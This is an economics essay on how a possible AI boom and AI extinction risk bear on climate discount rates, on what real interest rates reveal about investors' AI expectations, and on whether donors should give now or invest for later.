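All of these falling rates assume that the policy pays the same amount in every scenario. Gollier shows that changing this assumption can greatly change a project's value. In his example, η is 2, ρ is zero, and consumption either grows by 2.33% a year, with a probability of 90%, or shrinks by 1% a year. A certain $1,000 in a century is worth $747 today. If the project instead pays $1,100 when consumption grows and $100 when it shrinks, the expected payment is still $1,000, but it is worth just $83 because so little of the money arrives when people need it. A project that works like insurance, paying $500 when consumption grows and $5,500 when it shrinks, has the same expected payment but is worth $4,068.

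Since climate damage tends to grow with income, cutting emissions is more like the $83 project. Newell, Pizer and Prest (2021) account for this link in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*. Under their rule, an analyst calculates the damage for each possible growth path, discounts it at that path's own Ramsey rate, and only then averages the results. Otherwise, they point out, a dollar of damage in 2200 would count the same whether people then earned $150,000 or $5 million. The Biden administration treated uncertain growth similarly in its estimate of $190 a tonne.

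The shortcut can give a badly wrong answer when a boom is possible. With the same even odds of 10% and 1% growth, and a trillion-dollar loss that grows in step with income, discounting within each scenario gives $607 billion, as it did when growth was certain. The shortcut, which averages the damage first and then applies the declining rate of 3.4%, gives about $14 trillion.

Newell and colleagues chose ρ and η to fit both near-term interest rates and the past behavior of long-term rates. For a near-term rate of 3%, this gives an η of about 1.5. Their rule can be applied to an AI boom, but they took their growth scenarios from a statistical study of past growth, in which long-run rates of 1% to 3% are typical, so the scenarios give little or no weight to such a boom.

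Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model an AI boom. Spending by five technology companies rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, and they calculate that this makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. In their model, two more booms of that size may follow by 2030, and after that the chance of another is about 4% a year. AI adds a total of between 5 and 58 percentage points to output by 2030. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, though their slides apply that figure to the AI sector alone. Yet the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

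Their highest-growth version, in which AI takes over the whole economy, shows why. A 4% yearly chance that consumption jumps by 93% adds about 3.7 points to expected growth. But no boom arrives in 24 years out of 25, so people value a safe dollar about as much as before, and the discount rate on safe benefits rises only slightly. The reward for bearing risk rises more, by about three points. For a project whose benefits grow in step with income, such as cutting emissions, the two increases add up to about 3.7 points. The expected growth of the project's benefits rises by the same amount, so the boom roughly cancels out in this version too. The companies may also be wrong about AI, and Wachter and Wachter treat their boom as an upper limit if managers are too optimistic.

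### Extinction as a reason to discount

AI might also cause human extinction, and a climate benefit due in year t has value only if people are alive to receive it. If the hazard rate, the yearly chance of extinction, is h, humanity's chance of surviving to year t is e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount factor gives e^(−(ρ+h+ηg)t), so h adds to ρ. Stern's 0.1% is a hazard rate of this kind, and even that implies a chance of nearly 10% that humanity dies out within a century.

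Some people inside AI companies fear a similar risk within ten years. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race to build superintelligence (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put it at 10–20% (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). These are personal judgements, and there is no track record to check them against.

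Whether such a risk is temporary or recurring matters a great deal for discounting. The table gives the chance that people will still be alive to benefit.

| Extinction risk | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year (Stern) | 95% | 90% |
| 10% this decade, then none | 90% | 90% |
| 10% every decade | 59% | 35% |

If the danger ends with this decade, Hubinger's 10% reduces the value of a benefit a century away by about as much as Stern's 0.1% a year does. If the danger recurs every decade, it adds about one percentage point to the discount rate for as long as it continues. Hubinger's account fits a passing danger somewhat better. He considers current models low-risk and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. But each later generation of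 AI might be dangerous too. Someone who thinks the two patterns are equally likely should average their chances of survival, which gives 62% after a century.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, observes that AI seems most dangerous in the same futures in which it makes people richest. This weakens the case for adding the extinction hazard to the discount rate for climate benefits. In the example with even odds of 10% and 1% growth, if fast growth carries a 20% chance of extinction and slow growth carries none, the overall risk is 10%. But the value of preventing a fixed trillion-dollar loss stays at about $186 billion, because the fast-growth case contributed almost nothing to that value even before accounting for extinction. If the damage instead grows in step with income, the value falls by the full 10%.

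### Spending on the hazard itself

A higher risk of extinction makes a stable climate less valuable but makes reducing the risk of extinction more valuable. For example, halving a 10% risk raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, compared with half a percentage point for halving a 1% risk.

Growth also doesn't shrink the benefit of reducing extinction risk, as it can shrink the benefit of reducing climate damage. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. In his model with η at 2, a tenfold rise in consumption makes an extra dollar add only a hundredth as much to welfare, but people would pay about 115 times as many dollars for a year of life. The welfare loss from extinction is therefore slightly larger in a rich world than in a poor one.

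In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. With η at 1, the answer is 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, it is four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should switch the AI off at once in both cases. Much larger risks become acceptable if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. Without those health benefits, a high η means that growth from AI justifies only a small risk of extinction, so someone who uses a high η to argue against climate spending should also be reluctant to gamble on AI growth.

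Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stricter limit than Jones's one in three. With η at 1.5 and growth of 30% a year, they find that developing transformative AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The large difference between the two limits shows that such answers depend heavily on the model.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the best level of spending on AI safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In his main case, the existential risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. The benefit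 goes to people already alive, within ten years, so how we discount distant generations hardly affects this result. Giving weight to one future generation raises the figure to 29.5%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk from a range of zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. When he raised the top of the range to 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, the average rose to 20.7%. One per cent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

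But in a third of the original runs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The effect of spending is the weakest part of the calculation. Jones let the share of removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate vary from 0 to 99%, and nobody has measurements that would narrow that range.

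## What interest rates show, and whether donors should wait

When people lend money for 30 years, the interest rate they accept depends partly on what they expect the world to be like when they are repaid. Long-term rates might therefore show how much growth investors expect from AI.

### Why a boom should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly. Someone who expects to be very rich next year has little reason to save this year, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct next year has none. If many people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. Stock prices are a poorer gauge of these beliefs. Expecting extinction would lower them, but expecting a boom could raise or lower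 them, because profits would grow but investors would also discount those profits more heavily.

Chow and colleagues predict that real interest rates would be 31% if growth of 30% a year were certain, but real rates never passed 5% in their data. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so a buyer who holds it to maturity will lose about 70% of their purchasing power.

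So either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong. If they were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing at low rates or betting that rates would rise. Chow and colleagues thought there was easily $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone.

The economist Tyler Cowen's "Third Law" is that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow and colleagues blame the poor record of such propositions largely on bad measurement. Most researchers take ordinary bond yields and subtract a rough estimate of expected inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, which pay a real rate directly, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together,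 so there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

Later that year, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries over 30 years. They subtracted these from nominal yields to get many more real interest rates, and still found the link with expected growth, contrary to some other recent work. Expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any of these countries.

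The evidence on extinction is much thinner and comes mostly from individuals who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though they can still leave money to their children, which would be impossible after extinction.

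### When growth might leave rates low

Chow and colleagues acknowledge several exceptions in the June 2026 version of their paper. People who are very unsure about their future income may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates, and people who don't look ahead won't respond to a forecast at all.

New goods are a more interesting exception. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker gives the example of television, which has become better as well as cheaper. If AI creates things worth far more than anything on sale today, such as a drug that adds 20 healthy years, people may want to save for them. This also matters for climate policy. Future people could be much richer than we are and still have good uses for another dollar, which means that η is lower than it looks.

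The remaining exception is people who care only about their income relative to others. If they want money mainly to get ahead of their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone equally need not make an extra dollar less useful to them, so it gives them no reason to save less. Interest rates would then be a bad guide to policy, because a loss that fell on everyone equally would leave nobody worse off relative to others.

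### Real rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen considerably since the original argument. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. On 20 August 2026, the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

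AI seems to explain a small part of this. Strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and ranked inflation and government deficits as larger causes (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, also pointed to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. This differs from the mechanism Chow and colleagues described, because a company can borrow for data centres even if no one else expects to be rich. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real yields, so the rise is not just inflation.

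In March 2026, Halperin called the 30-year real rate of 2.75% high for the past 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (transcript in Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He thought investors were not very confident of 30% growth in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even 20. He said 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

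Even for explosive growth, interest rates rule out less than the 31% figure suggests, because nobody is certain of a boom. Suppose a bond's repayment in T years will be almost worthless to its owner if, by then, humanity has died out or explosive growth has lasted long enough to make everyone extremely rich. If the combined chance of these outcomes is p, the bond's price falls by a fraction p, and its yearly interest rate rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

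| Chance that repayment is nearly worthless | Added to the 10-year real rate | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If investors, like Evan Hubinger, saw a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the ten-year interest rate would be only about one percentage point higher. The rate has risen by 1.3 points since 2022, mostly for other reasons, so we can't infer from its current level that investors dismiss such a risk. If the theory is right, though, the current rate does imply that they put the chance of extinction or an explosive boom within ten years far below 50%.

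### What happens when a lab releases a model

Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering the main AI models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that yields on US government bonds fell around these dates. At some maturities they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls usually began two or three weeks before the release, when outside testers sometimes already had the model. If good news about AI made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen instead.

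They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The typical forecast date for general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that looked like good news. Yields did not rise around the other 13, possibly because those releases were only less impressive, not bad news about AI in general.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be due to chance by comparing them with yield changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Across all 30 releases, the falls were unlikely to be chance within 15 trading days either side of each release (a p-value of 0.04 after allowing for the many bonds tested), but the evidence was weaker at 30 trading days (0.13). The good-news releases passed the test in both windows. However, 30 releases is a small sample, and many other things move bond yields. When the Treasury announced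 in August 2026 that it would buy back more of its long-term debt, Tipswatch put the brief fall in 30-year yields at about 0.09 percentage points, almost as much as the average fall around a new AI model.

Under the standard theory, the falls in interest rates mean that each release made investors expect less growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Over 30 releases, the changes would add up to a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in expected annual growth. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI lowered expectations that much, and Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations.

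The most important result for discounting comes from the economist Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero (the abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*). In the model, AI replaces most human labour, and the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who can't buy those assets save heavily in case they lose their jobs, and their savings drive down the rate on safe bonds. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

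Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI might enrich only a small elite. They replied that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, so the elite's wish to spend early would still dominate. This argument works if the elite trades in the same bonds as everyone else. In Maresca's model, however, the people who set the price of safe bonds are largely those the boom leaves behind.

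Maresca has also produced the opposite result, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). He assumes that whoever is wealthy when AI arrives will control most of the AI labour, so people want to own capital and will lend only at high interest rates. In his model, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth. He says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities" (quoted in Blockworks, *AI could send interest rates higher*). Because that range is very wide, interest rates are a much less reliable gauge of AI than they seemed in 2023.

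The other explanations also allow growth expectations to rise while yields fall. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches people who save much of what they gain, which increases the supply of savings. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default over the whole period around the releases, which is some evidence against Kung's explanation. Risk can also hold safe rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, an AI boom raises them by only half a percentage point.

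### What this means for the climate discount rate

Someone who bases the discount rate on market interest rates has so far had little reason to raise it because of AI, but more reason to raise it because of other factors. If the 30-year real rate also applied over 50 years, its rise from 1.6% to 2.97% would cut the present value of preventing a fixed $1 trillion loss 50 years from now from $449 billion to $226 billion. If AI caused a fifth of that rise, AI alone would have cut the value only to about $392 billion.

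In a world like Maresca's second model, the same person would have to lower the discount rate to near zero during the fastest growth in history, and would want to spend more on preventing a fixed climate loss. This makes some sense, because the safe rate in that model is low because many people stay poor, and many victims of climate change may stay poor too. But if the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with how well shareholders do, the return on shares is the better comparison, and in that model it is more than 20 percentage points higher than the safe rate.

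Someone who derives the discount rate from ethics needs a separate growth forecast, because bond yields can't provide one. Yields can stay low through a boom. A boom that begins in 2070 would also hardly affect today's 30-year bond yields, though it would matter a lot to a planner valuing a loss in 2120.

### Whether donors should give now or invest

Donors face a similar choice between spending money on today's problems and investing it to give away a larger sum later. The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of the second option, often called patient philanthropy. Most people are impatient, so interest rates include a reward for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people at all dates doesn't need that reward but still earns it, and it compounds over decades.

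How much a donor gains by waiting depends on who receives the money. In this table the market's ρ is 1%, η is 1, the fund earns the Ramsey rate, and the donor waits 50 years.

| Growth | Fund multiplies by | Recipients' income multiplies by | Good done, compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, shared by recipients | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.65 times |
| 10%, shared by recipients | 245 | 148 | 1.65 times |
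| 10%, but recipients' income grows at 1% | 245 | 1.65 | 148 times |

Faster growth gives a donor no extra reason to wait if the recipients share in it, because the fund gets bigger but each dollar does less for people who are already rich. All of the gain from waiting in the first two rows comes from other people's impatience. Waiting becomes very attractive only if the donor's investments grow rapidly while the recipients stay poor and no one else helps them while the donor waits.

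Trammell argues that a 1% yearly risk of extinction should add about one percentage point to interest rates. A donor's fund would then grow faster by just enough, on average, to make up for the chance that nobody survives to spend it, so the risk would not be a reason to spend sooner. This holds only if investors recognize the risk. A donor who believes in a 1% yearly risk that markets ignore loses about 1% a year by waiting, without higher interest to make up for it.

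Such a donor might go further and borrow. Chow and colleagues suggested in 2023 that philanthropists who expected transformative AI soon could borrow at low real rates and spend the money on AI safety immediately. Borrowing is much less attractive at long-term real rates of around 3% than it was at 1.6%, and a charity would pay a higher rate than the Treasury does.

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued in 2026 for a middle course, in which donors invest now and spend most of their money during the period of rapid AI progress. They expect investments exposed to AI to return perhaps 10 to 100 times the amount invested. At a tenfold return, giving today is better only if a dollar does more than ten times as much good now as it will then, a condition most charities would find hard to meet.

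If the chance of a tenfold return is only 20%, and otherwise the fund just keeps its value, the average return falls to 2.8 times. Even that may overstate the benefit of waiting, because a boom that multiplies the value of one donor's AI shares by ten will do the same for everyone else who holds them. Some of those people will also give money away, and the best projects may no longer be short of funds.

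The main reply to MacAskill and Davidson is that money given early does more good, because humans still influence what happens. A grant today might train a researcher who later runs a safety team, or pay for work on a law before companies have built businesses that depend on not having it. Once AI systems do most of the research and make many of the decisions, donors may be able to change little, however much they give. If the good a dollar can do shrinks by a third each year, even a fund that grows by 30% a year will do less good the longer the donor waits.

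Whether donors should wait therefore depends on the cause. A donor who wants to help whoever is poor in 2060 can wait, as long as the money is safe and the recipients are still poor by then. Climate donors lose some opportunities by waiting, since a coal plant that opens next year may run for decades. Donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have the least time. They can't count on selling their shares at peak prices in time to help, because the largest returns might come only after companies have built the systems that the money was meant to make safe.
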